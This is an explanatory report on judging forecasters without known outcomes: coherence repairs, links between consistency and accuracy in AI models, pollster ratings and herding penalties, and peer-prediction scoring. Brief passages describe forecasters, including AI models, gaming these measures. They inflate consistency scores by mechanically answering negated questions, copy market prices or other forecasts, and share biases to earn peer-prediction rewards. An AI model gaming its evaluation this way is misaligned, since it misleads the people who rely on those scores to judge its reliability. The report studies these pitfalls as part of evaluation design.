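| Rule used for the repair | Violation of that rule, before and after | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
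| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.172 |

Each repair reduced violations of the rule it used. But repairing negation made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. After four rounds, violations of the negation rule had almost disappeared, but violations of the conditional-probability rule had more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. The other two repairs made the forecasts slightly more accurate. When the researchers combined the negation and paraphrase repairs, the Brier score worsened again, reaching 0.202 after four rounds. They concluded that the method didn't reliably improve accuracy or reduce violations of the rules it hadn't used.

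This doesn't contradict the dominance theorem, which guarantees an improvement only in the total score for a repaired set. ArbitrageForecaster keeps one forecast from each set and discards the others. A plausible explanation for the negation result is that GPT-4o-mini was worse at the negated questions, so the repair mixed a worse forecast into a better one.

The system also makes the repair that suits the logarithmic score, but the researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. Suppose the forecasts are 90% that an event will happen and 30% that it won't. The logarithmic repair changes them to about 82% and 18%, while the Brier repair would give 80% and 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the logarithmic repair raises the total squared error from 1.30 to about 1.35. So even the total error for the set can rise when the repair and the evaluation use different scores.

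The paraphrase repair may have helped simply because it averages two answers to the same question (on a log-odds scale). Averaging reduces noise even when coherence isn't the goal.

### Repairing implausible forecasts

FutureSearch reports better results from a different kind of repair. Its leading example is an agent that gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, since Austria is one such country and 7% is less than 8%. But they imply that if Russia does invade any such countries, there is an 88% chance that Austria will be among them, which is absurd. A sensible repair raises the 8% slightly and lowers the 7% a lot.

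A language model repairs an agent's forecasts on a large scale by reviewing them in groups with a common theme and changing the ones that are inconsistent with each other. It reviews the questions in date order, so each change uses only questions the agent could already have seen. FutureSearch then scored the original and revised forecasts against the same outcomes.

The revised forecasts had better Brier scores for all nine agents, and the improvement was statistically significant for four of them:

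| Agent | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5, run with OpenAI's own agent software | 0.0017 |

The other five gains ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0014. The review left many forecasts unchanged. On those it changed, the average gain across all agents was 0.0048, which is what an agent would gain by cutting a 7% forecast to 1% for an event that doesn't happen. Agents whose forecasts needed more changes generally gained more, which makes sense if the review was correcting real mistakes.

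The two methods get their extra information from different sources. ArbitrageForecaster uses only the laws of probability and the base model's answers to newly machine-generated questions. FutureSearch's reviewer uses forecasts that the agents researched individually, along with its own knowledge of the world. No law of probability could show that 7% is too high for Austria. The dominance theorem therefore offers no guarantee for this kind of repair, and a reviewer with poor judgment could make the forecasts worse.

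It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from consistency, because any second opinion from a capable model might improve a forecast. A fair test would have the same model revise each forecast without seeing the related ones, and FutureSearch reports no such comparison. The date order stops information from leaking between questions, but the reviewer may still have learned about the outcomes in training. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells forecasting systems, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment. Still, all nine agents improved, which is better evidence than Paleka and colleagues' mixed results with one small model from 2024.

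### Repairing human judgments

People's probabilities are often much less coherent than those of current AI models, so there is more to repair. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case about a detainee who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. They estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% for the half who used a standard intelligence technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and 154% for the others.

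The researchers moved each analyst's answers to the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the repaired answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original.

These figures make the repair look more impressive than it was. When the researchers repaired randomly generated answers, the average error also fell, from 33 points to 21 (36%). Most of the benefit therefore came from bringing the totals down to 100%, which requires no insight into the case. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5 points, slightly lower than the typical analyst's error after repair. Averaging did add something, because larger groups of analysts ranked the four tribes more accurately, whereas averaging more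 random answers did not improve the ranking.

The researchers measured error against an answer they calculated with Bayes' rule, assuming that the 12 characteristics were independent within each tribe. There were no real outcomes, and all the results come from a single problem. Dividing each analyst's answers by their total is simpler than projection and gave a slightly lower error, 13 points.

Coherence can also determine how much weight each person gets when an organisation combines their judgments. Mandel and colleagues gave full weight to perfectly coherent analysts and less to the others the more incoherent they were. An analyst who said 50% for all four tribes would have received 8% of the full weight. Weighting analysts this way did slightly worse than weighting them equally.

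Earlier studies had found that giving more weight to more coherent people improves accuracy. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013), people judged the truth of answers to general-knowledge questions, such as who first walked on the moon. Repairing inconsistencies in their probabilities made them more accurate, and adding the weighting made them substantially more accurate still. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility, judged partly from their coherence, gave significantly more accurate results than repair without weights.

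Mandel and colleagues suggest the difference lies in the tasks. On general-knowledge questions, people who know the answers tend to be more coherent, so coherence helps identify them. In the tribe problem, every analyst received all the relevant information, so the weights could not favor analysts who knew more.

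## Are more consistent forecasters also more accurate?

In the three main tests on AI forecasters, the more consistent systems were usually more accurate too, as measured by Brier score. But the tests covered few systems, many of them closely related, and none shows that making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate.

| Study | Forecasters | Correlation between consistency and accuracy | Pairs separated by consistency | Pairs separated by Brier score |
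|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | eight models from 2024, in several setups | 0.49 to 0.85 | – | – |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 models, mostly from 2026 | 0.91 (ranks) | 101 of 105 | 32 of 105 |
| FutureSearch | nine agents from 2026 | 0.85 (ranks) | 26 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

### Which checks predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They compared each forecaster's rule violations with its Brier score on 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions written from news articles. In the table below, a positive number means the more consistent forecasters were more accurate. "Profit" is the guaranteed profit against a market maker, and "frequentist" is the measure that allows for noise.

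| Rule | Platforms, profit | Platforms, frequentist | News, profit | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Most of these correlations are unstable. The correlation for the expected-evidence rule on platform questions is 0.20 by one measure and 0.77 by the other, even though both use the same forecasts. Consistency on negation predicted accuracy fairly well on one set of questions but had a weak negative correlation with it on the other. Such instability is expected with so few forecasters. With a dozen independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.83.

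The conditional-probability rule did well on both sets of questions, and so did a version of it with three events (0.69 to 0.78). Picking the best of ten rules makes that rule look better than it is, but a lucky result is less likely to repeat on new questions. The conditional rule is also harder to satisfy without knowing how events are related. A forecaster that gives every question 50% satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules, but it breaks the conditional rule because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

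### A task where nobody can do well

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link, but their task makes one likely, because historical frequencies are almost the best guide anyone has to the next day's returns. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster that used only the curve's frequencies would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205 on their 14 events. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so the accuracy ranking mostly reflects how closely each model stayed to the usual frequencies. A model that strays from them by different amounts in different sessions becomes both less coherent and less accurate. A forecaster can more easily be consistent but wrong on questions where some forecasters know much more than others.

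Incoherence also directly reduces accuracy somewhat. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average guaranteed profit of 0.199. This means that, on average, at least one of its 14 forecasts for a stock-day was off by about 20 points or more, whatever the right probabilities were. These errors add at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, to its expected Brier score. The corresponding minimum for the most coherent model is practically zero. Since 0.003 is a small part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models, most of the link between consistency and accuracy probably has another explanation.

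Memorized outcomes probably had little effect on the correlation. Several models had training data from after the forecast dates, and a model that had memorized every outcome would strengthen the correlation, because it would have perfect coherence and a perfect Brier score of zero. But no model's Brier score was anywhere near zero.

### Nine related agents

FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how far a reviewing model moved an agent's forecasts when it repaired them. The reviewing model moved Claude Opus 5's forecasts by 0.96 percentage points per question and Claude Sonnet 5's by 2.04. Opus 5 was the most accurate agent and Sonnet 5 the least.

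The rank correlation of 0.85 depends heavily on these two agents. Both measures rank one of them first and the other last. Without them, the correlation among the other seven falls to 0.68, which is not statistically significant with so few agents. Opus 5's first place is also the least certain result, because of the recent training data mentioned earlier.

The nine agents also provide less evidence than nine independent agents would, because they use only six underlying models, from two companies, and some differ only in their settings or in the software around the model. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's scores in two software setups had a correlation of 0.91 across questions. If one setup is both consistent and accurate, the other probably will be too.

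The measure may also partly test accuracy, because the reviewer relies partly on its own knowledge of the world, as in the example of Russia invading Austria. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that disagree with it will tend to be less accurate, even if their forecasts are perfectly consistent with one another. The score also comes from a minority of the questions. According to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, most questions in the benchmark have no related ones to compare them with, so the reviewer leaves them alone.

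### General ability as a common cause

Better models tend to be better at everything, including logic and forecasting. Consistency and accuracy could therefore rise together without either causing the other.

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency scores with results on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, as predictors of forecasting accuracy. Models' error rates on MMLU's college-level questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The overall consistency scores had somewhat stronger correlations, at 0.62 to 0.85 and 0.49 to 0.66 respectively. The researchers accept that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models tend to have more of both.

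To find out how much consistency adds, an evaluator can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things are related when a third is held constant. Let *r* be the correlation between consistency and accuracy, *g* the correlation between exam results and accuracy, and *h* the correlation between exam results and consistency. Then

partial correlation = (*r* − *gh*) / √((1 − *g*²)(1 − *h*²))

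With *r* at 0.62 and *g* at 0.55, the partial correlation is 0.48 if *h* is 0.5, and 0.36 if *h* is 0.8. Both figures would probably overstate what consistency adds, because one exam measures general ability imperfectly.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that accuracy and consistency have a common cause in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They asked six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. The larger models were more accurate and more stable across wordings. Letting the models reason at length before answering also improved both.

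If general ability drives both consistency and accuracy, a developer can still use consistency to guess which of two new models will forecast better, provided nothing has changed the models' consistency without changing their general ability. But the developer might learn nearly as much by giving the models an ordinary exam.

### Telling models apart

Consistency scores separate more pairs of systems than Brier scores do. This shows that they are precise, but they could be measuring something other than forecasting accuracy. Average answer length would probably separate nearly all of the 105 pairs too, but it wouldn't show which model forecasts better.

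In Andrews and Sarkar's study, at least 69 pairs of models differed significantly in coherence but not in Brier score. The more coherent model in such a pair may be more accurate by an amount too small to detect, or it may not be more accurate at all. The extra precision from measuring consistency is valuable only if consistency is also linked to accuracy among nearly equal models, for which there is the least evidence.

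A better test would count how often the more consistent system is also the more accurate one, using only pairs of systems that the Brier score can separate. FutureSearch comes close by reporting that both measures put Opus 5 alone in first place. The measures agree less at the bottom of the ranking, where consistency separates Sonnet 5 from all eight other agents but Brier scores can't separate it from the agent just above it.

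### Contrary evidence from question answering

Researchers have also compared accuracy with the stability of repeated answers on questions with known answers. The best-known negative result comes from Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*. They reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and concluded that consistency and accuracy were independent.

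These correlations are weaker evidence against a link between consistency and accuracy than they seem. They came from one model's answers to different questions, so they don't show whether more consistent models are more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the text of each answer with reference answers, and the two methods they used to do this had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other.

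*Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) tested models on TruthfulQA, an unusual benchmark because larger models of the time often did worse on it. When four sizes of Meta's OPT model always gave their most likely answer, their ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by consistency, on the main measures of each. But GPT-3, the strongest model in the study, ranked first on both.

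Newer models give a different result on the same benchmark. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and counted how often a model's grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed when they reworded a question. Calculated from their published figures, the rank correlation between accuracy and stability is 0.89 on TruthfulQA and −0.21 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were the most stable models on SimpleQA because they declined to answer more than 95% of the questions, and both got less than 1% right. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate at 38%, but its grade changed on 30% of the questions.

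Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a model has probability *a* of answering each of two wordings correctly, independently of the other, its grades will differ with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). That is 50% when *a* is 50%, 18% when *a* is 90%, and 2% when *a* is 1%, so models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong will look stable. These results therefore apply only loosely to forecasters that state probabilities.

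Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found the same two kinds of stability on a larger scale. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in six wordings, and measured how often each model chose the same option for all six. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging about 24% with four options to choose from. They would get these scores if they all picked the same option on every question, which would make them perfectly consistent but only about as accurate as guessing.

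When Paleka and colleagues measured the correlation between consistency and accuracy, they left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. They wanted to avoid inflating the correlation by including forecasters that are both inaccurate and inconsistent. But leaving out inaccurate forecasters that are very consistent would also inflate it. Their correlations apply only to forecasters already known to do at least as well as always saying 50%, and an evaluator without outcomes can't check whether a new system meets that condition.

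### What happens when someone changes consistency directly?

In most of the systems described so far, consistency was probably a by-product of understanding more about the world. Once developers reward consistency itself, a model can improve its score without learning anything about the world, for example by recognising negated questions and subtracting its forecast for the original question from 100%. Its consistency score then rises while its accuracy stays the same, so the earlier correlation between the two no longer applies to that model.

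Paleka and colleagues warn that making forecasts more consistent may not make them more accurate. When they adjusted forecasts to follow the negation rule, they almost eliminated violations of that rule but made the Brier score worse.

Other changes can also affect accuracy and consistency differently. Lunardi and colleagues had models reason through each question five times and take a majority vote. Among the models that could do this reliably, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across wordings fell by about 7%. Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning improved both, perhaps because they used newer models with a built-in reasoning mode.

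Enforcing one kind of coherence can make one system more accurate and another less accurate. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two text classifiers, Jev and Laya, on customer requests of 150 types, grouped into ten broad categories. Each system first chose directly among all 150 types. Joy then recalculated each type's probability by multiplying the probability of its category by the probability of that type within the category, which guarantees that the types in a category add up to the category's probability. This lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Jev's accuracy also fell and Laya's also rose on two other datasets. On one of them, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its calibration error grew from 0.046 to 0.124.

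Some evidence suggests that improving accuracy also improves consistency, whether or not the reverse is true. The small model that Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained to forecast accurately also became slightly more consistent overall, though not on every rule.

A single mistaken premise can make a forecaster consistent but wrong. If it wrongly expects a recession, it will give probabilities that are too high for layoffs, bankruptcies and interest-rate cuts, and all of them will fit together. FutureSearch argues that a forecaster is unlikely to be consistent but wrong, because each forecast would have to look reasonable by itself and all of them would have to be wrong in a coordinated direction, which "takes effort". This underestimates how easily one premise can coordinate the errors. Models that learn from similar text may also share mistaken premises, so comparing several models won't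 necessarily reveal the problem.

### Questions decades away

No study has tested the link on questions that take decades to resolve. FutureSearch's questions resolve within weeks or months, and Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy only on the next day's returns. FutureSearch still calls consistency the best available signal for deciding which agents to trust on questions that nobody can grade in time. However, it wouldn't trust any single number for forecasts a decade ahead.

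The average guaranteed profit was three to four times as large for Andrews and Sarkar's forecasts of one-day returns two to ten years ahead as for their forecasts of the next day's return, although historical frequencies are the obvious guide for both. Coherence at one horizon is therefore a poor predictor of coherence at another.

The accuracy ranking can change too. When FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two software setups, the setups tied on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other about 0.145, a statistically significant difference. If forecasting one month further ahead can change the ranking, assuming that a link between consistency and accuracy on short-range questions will hold for 30-year forecasts is risky.

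Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can compare forecasters' accuracy with their earlier consistency scores, which would extend the evidence from months to a few years.

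## Should agreement with other forecasters count for or against a forecaster?

Agreement between forecasters is evidence that they are right only if they reached their answers separately. If an evaluator rewards agreement, forecasters can earn the reward by copying one another. Election polling is a good example of the problem because pollsters survey the same races, can see one another's results, and soon learn how wrong they were. A poll reports a margin rather than a probability, but evaluators can score it much the same way.

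### How Silver Bulletin rates pollsters

Silver Bulletin, forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, last updated its ratings of more than 500 pollsters in January 2026. The Washington Post ranked first, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026). Silver developed the rating method at FiveThirtyEight, which he founded.

The rating starts with a pollster's average error, the difference between the margin in its polls and the margin in the election. If a poll puts the Democrat ahead by 4 points and the Republican wins by 1, the error is 5 points. Only polls from the last three weeks of a campaign count. According to Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, the average error since 1998 is 5.9 points.

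Some races are harder to poll than others, and presidential primaries are the hardest. Silver Bulletin therefore compares each poll's error with the errors of other pollsters' polls of the same race, adjusting for differences such as sample size. A pollster that misses by 5 points in a primary where comparable polls missed by 9 scores −4 for that race, and lower scores are better. Silver Bulletin calls the average of these scores Advanced Plus-Minus.

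A pollster with only a few polls may just have been lucky, so the next step moves short records towards the mean. If the formula added 20 polls of average quality to every pollster's record, a firm that beat its rivals by 2 points over 5 polls would get credit for only 0.4 points (2 × 5/25), and a firm that did so over 80 polls would get 1.6. The rating also favours firms that belong to professional organisations that promote transparency.

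A long record protects a good pollster's rating from one bad year. Ann Selzer's final 2024 poll showed Kamala Harris ahead in Iowa, which Donald Trump won by 13 points. Her firm's average error for that election cycle was 12.8 points, the worst of any firm with at least five polls, but the firm kept a B+ rating because of its earlier results.

### Why an accuracy score encourages herding

Suppose ten pollsters survey the same race one after another. Their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about what chance produces in a sample of 800 people. If all ten publish what they find, the typical error of their average is 3.5/√10, or 1.1 points.

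Now suppose each pollster tries to make its poll as accurate as possible. The second publishes the midpoint between its own result and the first poll. The third gives its own result a weight of one third and the latest published poll two thirds, and so on. The tenth pollster's own result counts for only a tenth of the number it publishes.

| What the pollsters publish | Typical error of one poll | Typical error of the average |
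|---|---|---|
| Their own results | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Blends with the latest poll | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Herding almost halves the error of a typical poll but makes the average worse, because the first few results count many times over. An accuracy score would reward every pollster after the first for herding. Silver Bulletin likewise argues that herding in real polls may help individual firms but reduces the benefit of averaging. AI forecasters have a similar incentive on ForecastBench, where copying the market price would have beaten most entrants.

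Silver's method therefore includes a herding penalty. It measures how far a pollster's results usually are from the average of the polls already published, and compares this with the minimum expected from sampling error alone. With samples of 800 people, a pollster's results should differ from the average by about 2.8 points even if the average is exactly right. If they differ by only 1.5 points, the pollster is probably adjusting them, and the penalty makes its rating worse.

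Agreement counts against a pollster only when it is closer than would be expected by chance. The penalty doesn't reward disagreement, since publishing a wild result still raises a pollster's average error.

### POLLSCORE and transparency

After Silver left, FiveThirtyEight shortened its name to 538 and replaced his method. In its new ratings, from January 2024, it graded 540 polling organisations on accuracy and transparency. Morris, who designed the ratings, explains them in *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538*.

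According to the definitions FiveThirtyEight published with its data, its accuracy score, POLLSCORE, combined a pollster's error with its bias. If two pollsters had the same average error, POLLSCORE ranked the one whose misses cancelled out above the one that always overestimated the same party.

Under the separate Transparency Score, each poll earned one point for each of ten criteria it met, such as publishing the exact wording of its questions (Marquette University, 2024). Pollsters could also gain credit by sharing data with a public archive. 538 then combined accuracy and transparency into a rating of up to three stars. *What are the best pollsters in America?* describes firms with 1.5 to 1.9 stars as "decent", but they typically did poorly on either accuracy or transparency.

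A pollster that publishes its methods has less room to adjust a result without anyone noticing, though publishing them doesn't make its polls accurate. ABC News closed 538 in 2025, so nobody updates these ratings any more.

### Correcting a steady lean

A pollster's house effect is its steady lean towards one party compared with other pollsters surveying the same race. Silver Bulletin estimates these leans and adjusts its polling averages for them. If a firm's polls are usually 3 points better for Democrats than other polls taken at the same time, Silver Bulletin shifts them up to 3 points towards Republicans. It removes nearly the whole difference for a firm that polls constantly, but only a small fraction for one that has polled a race once or twice, because the difference may be due to chance.

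The method first averages the unadjusted polls and measures each firm's lean against that average. It then corrects the polls, computes a new average, measures the leans again, and repeats until the numbers stop improving. Highly rated pollsters have the most influence on the average, and the method moves other firms' polls towards it.

A firm with a known lean can therefore be very useful. If it always favours Democrats by 3 points and shows them gaining 4 points since last month, the lean doesn't affect the 4-point change. Experts who rate individual races for Congress can also be useful despite a known bias. Silver Bulletin found that until late in a campaign they tend to assume an evenly balanced national climate. In August 2026 their ratings implied a Democratic lead of about 2 points, while Silver Bulletin's model without those ratings showed a lead of about 7. The model removes this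 bias and keeps the experts' opinion of which races are better or worse for each party.

Subtracting a constant can't correct herding, because the size and direction of the adjustment depend on what the pollster found and what others had published. Suppose the published average has Democrats ahead by 2 points, and a pollster finds them ahead by 8 but publishes 3. Subtracting a constant won't recover the 8. If the pollster just copied the average, nothing could recover its own result from the published number. Silver Bulletin has a similar worry about the experts, who may look at its forecasts before they rate a race, in which case its model would be treating its own forecasts as independent evidence.

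House-effect corrections also can't remove a lean that all pollsters share, because they compare each firm only with the others. In 2024, polls had an unusually low average error of 4.5 points, but nearly all of them underestimated Republicans, by 2.9 points on average.

### What correlated errors do to an average

Shared leans matter because they survive averaging. If *n* polls have errors with standard deviation *s*, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the typical error of their average is

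*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*)

If ten polls each have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, their average has a standard error of 1.1 points when their errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 3.5 × √(5.5/10), or 2.6 points. Ten such polls are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more could not bring the standard error below about 2.5 points.

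Correlated polls also look more trustworthy than independent ones because they differ less from one another. With a correlation of 0.5, the part of the error that differs between polls has a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points. Someone who saw that scatter and assumed the polls were independent would expect their average to be off by about 0.8 points, but the real figure is more than three times as large.

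Herding is one cause of correlated errors, but pollsters who never look at one another's results can also share a mistake. The average is unreliable in both cases, though only the first case would justify a herding penalty.

### Testing for herding

In a close race, the margin in a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of about 100/√*n* points. For 400 people that is 5 points, so even if the race is exactly tied, only 38% of such polls should show a margin within 2.5 points. With 900 people, 55% should.

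Silver used this reasoning shortly before the 2024 election, in an analysis quoted by Hot Air (2024). Of 249 recent swing-state polls, 193 (78%) had the candidates within 2.5 points of each other. Given the sample sizes, he expected about 55% to be that close. The Daily Wire's *Nate Silver Explains Why He Is Skeptical Of Battleground State Polling* reports that he put the chance of at least this many close polls at 1 in 9.5 trillion.

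However, those odds assume that pollsters publish the results of simple random samples. Real pollsters weight their samples, for example by counting Republicans more heavily if too few of them answered. Wang (2024) replied in *Herding, or judgment?* that weighting can look like herding because it also brings polls closer together. In his example, 45% of the electorate leans Democratic, 10% is independent and 45% leans Republican, and the three groups vote Democratic with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%.

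Without weighting, the variance of one person's vote (coded 0 or 1) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Weighting every sample to the correct mix of groups leaves only the variation within each group:

0.9 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.106

The standard deviation therefore falls by about 35%. In a tied race, the share of 900-person polls within 2.5 points rises from 55% to 75%. If 75% is the right expectation for Silver's 249 polls, the chance of 193 or more close ones is about one in five, so that many would not be suspicious. The 75% figure is generous, because not every pollster weights by party and none knows the exact mix. But the calculation shows that the 1 in 9.5 trillion figure depends almost entirely on assuming simple random sampling.

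A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research later tested both explanations. Its report, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that swing-state polls had moved closer together. In the last two weeks of the campaign, the standard deviation of their margins within a state averaged 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016.

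To find out why, they measured how far each poll was from the average of other polls in the week before its release, and from the average in the week after. A pollster can copy only results that are already public, so polls by a firm that herds should be closer to the earlier average. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer, and with so many firms, one such result could easily be due to chance.

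They also took the raw data from dozens of polls and weighted them all the same way. In one comparison, weighting by demographics alone cut the standard deviation of the errors from 7.6 points to 4.0. Adding people's 2020 votes didn't reduce the standard deviation further, but it cut the average error from 5.5 points to 3.4. With both kinds of weights, the polls varied about as much as they did with the pollsters' own weights, so the close agreement of 2024 could have arisen without pollsters copying each other.

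This is better evidence than Silver's odds, though it doesn't rule out herding. The before-and-after test works best if a few firms copy and the rest don't. If every firm moved its results towards the same stable average, each firm's polls would be about as close to the polls published before them as to those published after. Many members of the task force also work for pollsters or for news organisations that run polls. Silver Bulletin still attributed some of the low error in 2024 to herding.

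Silver's test doesn't transfer to AI forecasters. Sampling error guarantees that honest polls will differ somewhat, but two good forecasters with the same information could honestly give the same probability. A herding penalty for forecasts that are too close together would punish them. Hiding other people's forecasts is a safer way to keep AI forecasters independent, and Metaculus already does this in its contests between bots and professionals.

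### The 2026 midterms

Polls made a large shared error in the November 2026 midterms, this time underestimating Democrats. In the last three weeks before the election, national polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the vote for the House of Representatives. Ten days after the election, they were on track to win it by about 14, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). Subtracting the polls' 2024 bias would have increased the error by lowering the forecast to about 6 points.

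The average of ten independent polls, each with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, would practically never miss by at least 5 points. If the polls' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would miss by that much in about one election in 20.

Morris blames most of the miss on pollsters' models of who would vote, and thinks that most good samples represented the public's politics well. In Wang's example, if the real electorate is 48% Democratic-leaning and 42% Republican-leaning but pollsters weight to 45% each, every one of them will underestimate the Democratic margin by 4.8 points. Pasek and colleagues had warned a year earlier that similar methods could amplify shared blind spots, and mentioned turnout assumptions as an example. The polls did contain a clue, because they consistently showed Democrats to be more enthusiastic, according to a Pew Research Center finding quoted in Political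 Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026).

Others judged the polls more favorably. Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail 'Great Night'* (2026) cites a Guardian report that experts were hailing a "great night" because polls had predicted much of the Democratic wave. But *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) found that final polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina, and that the largest errors exceeded nine points. Stevenson's figures date from the day after the election, when several states were still counting votes.

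Nobody appears to have published a herding test for 2026 yet. The shared miss alone isn't evidence of herding, because a common turnout mistake would produce the same result.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Some evaluators reward agreement because they have no outcome to score forecasts against. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and scores forecasters on how well they predict the other group's median forecast.

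An evaluator might penalise a forecaster by (*p* − *m*)², where *p* is its forecast and *m* is the other group's median. The forecaster minimises its expected penalty by reporting the value it expects *m* to have. If the other group has similar information and is trying to be accurate, that value is the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes two studies by Karger's group. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule, or no score. Forecasts were significantly more accurate under reciprocal scoring than with no score, and the small difference in accuracy between reciprocal scoring and the proper scoring rule wasn't significant. The two scored groups spent about the same amount of time on the questions and consulted about the same number of sources.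 The review adds that the design was closer to scoring people against a trusted substitute for the outcome than to having two groups predict each other. The second study had no observable outcome, so the study shows how to run the method but not whether the answers were right.

Reciprocal scoring works badly when one forecaster knows more than the others. Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 50% chance, except one forecaster who has read a document and now thinks the chance is 80%. Reciprocal scoring penalizes that forecaster by 0.09 for honestly reporting 80%, and by nothing for reporting 50%. A proper scoring rule would instead reward the forecaster for sharing what it knows. Both groups could also get perfect reciprocal scores by answering 50% to every question.

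Peer prediction, a broader family of methods that score people against one another's reports, includes ways to discourage such empty agreement. In a version Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, two judges label many items. Each judge gains a point if their labels for the same item match, but loses a point if their labels for two different items match. If both judges call everything "good", each gains and loses a point every time, for a net score of zero.

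Suppose half of a set of essays are good, and two honest judges are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on the same essay 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and match on different essays 50% of the time, so their average reward is the difference, 0.18. Suppose instead that both judges call the longer half of the essays good. They always agree on the same essay and still match on different ones half the time, so their reward rises to 0.50. The method gives no reward for constant answers, but it rewards judges more for sharing a bias than for judging honestly.

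### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Peer prediction is therefore risky for AI systems if their errors are correlated, and there is good evidence that they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This excludes agreement that comes from both being right.

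| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
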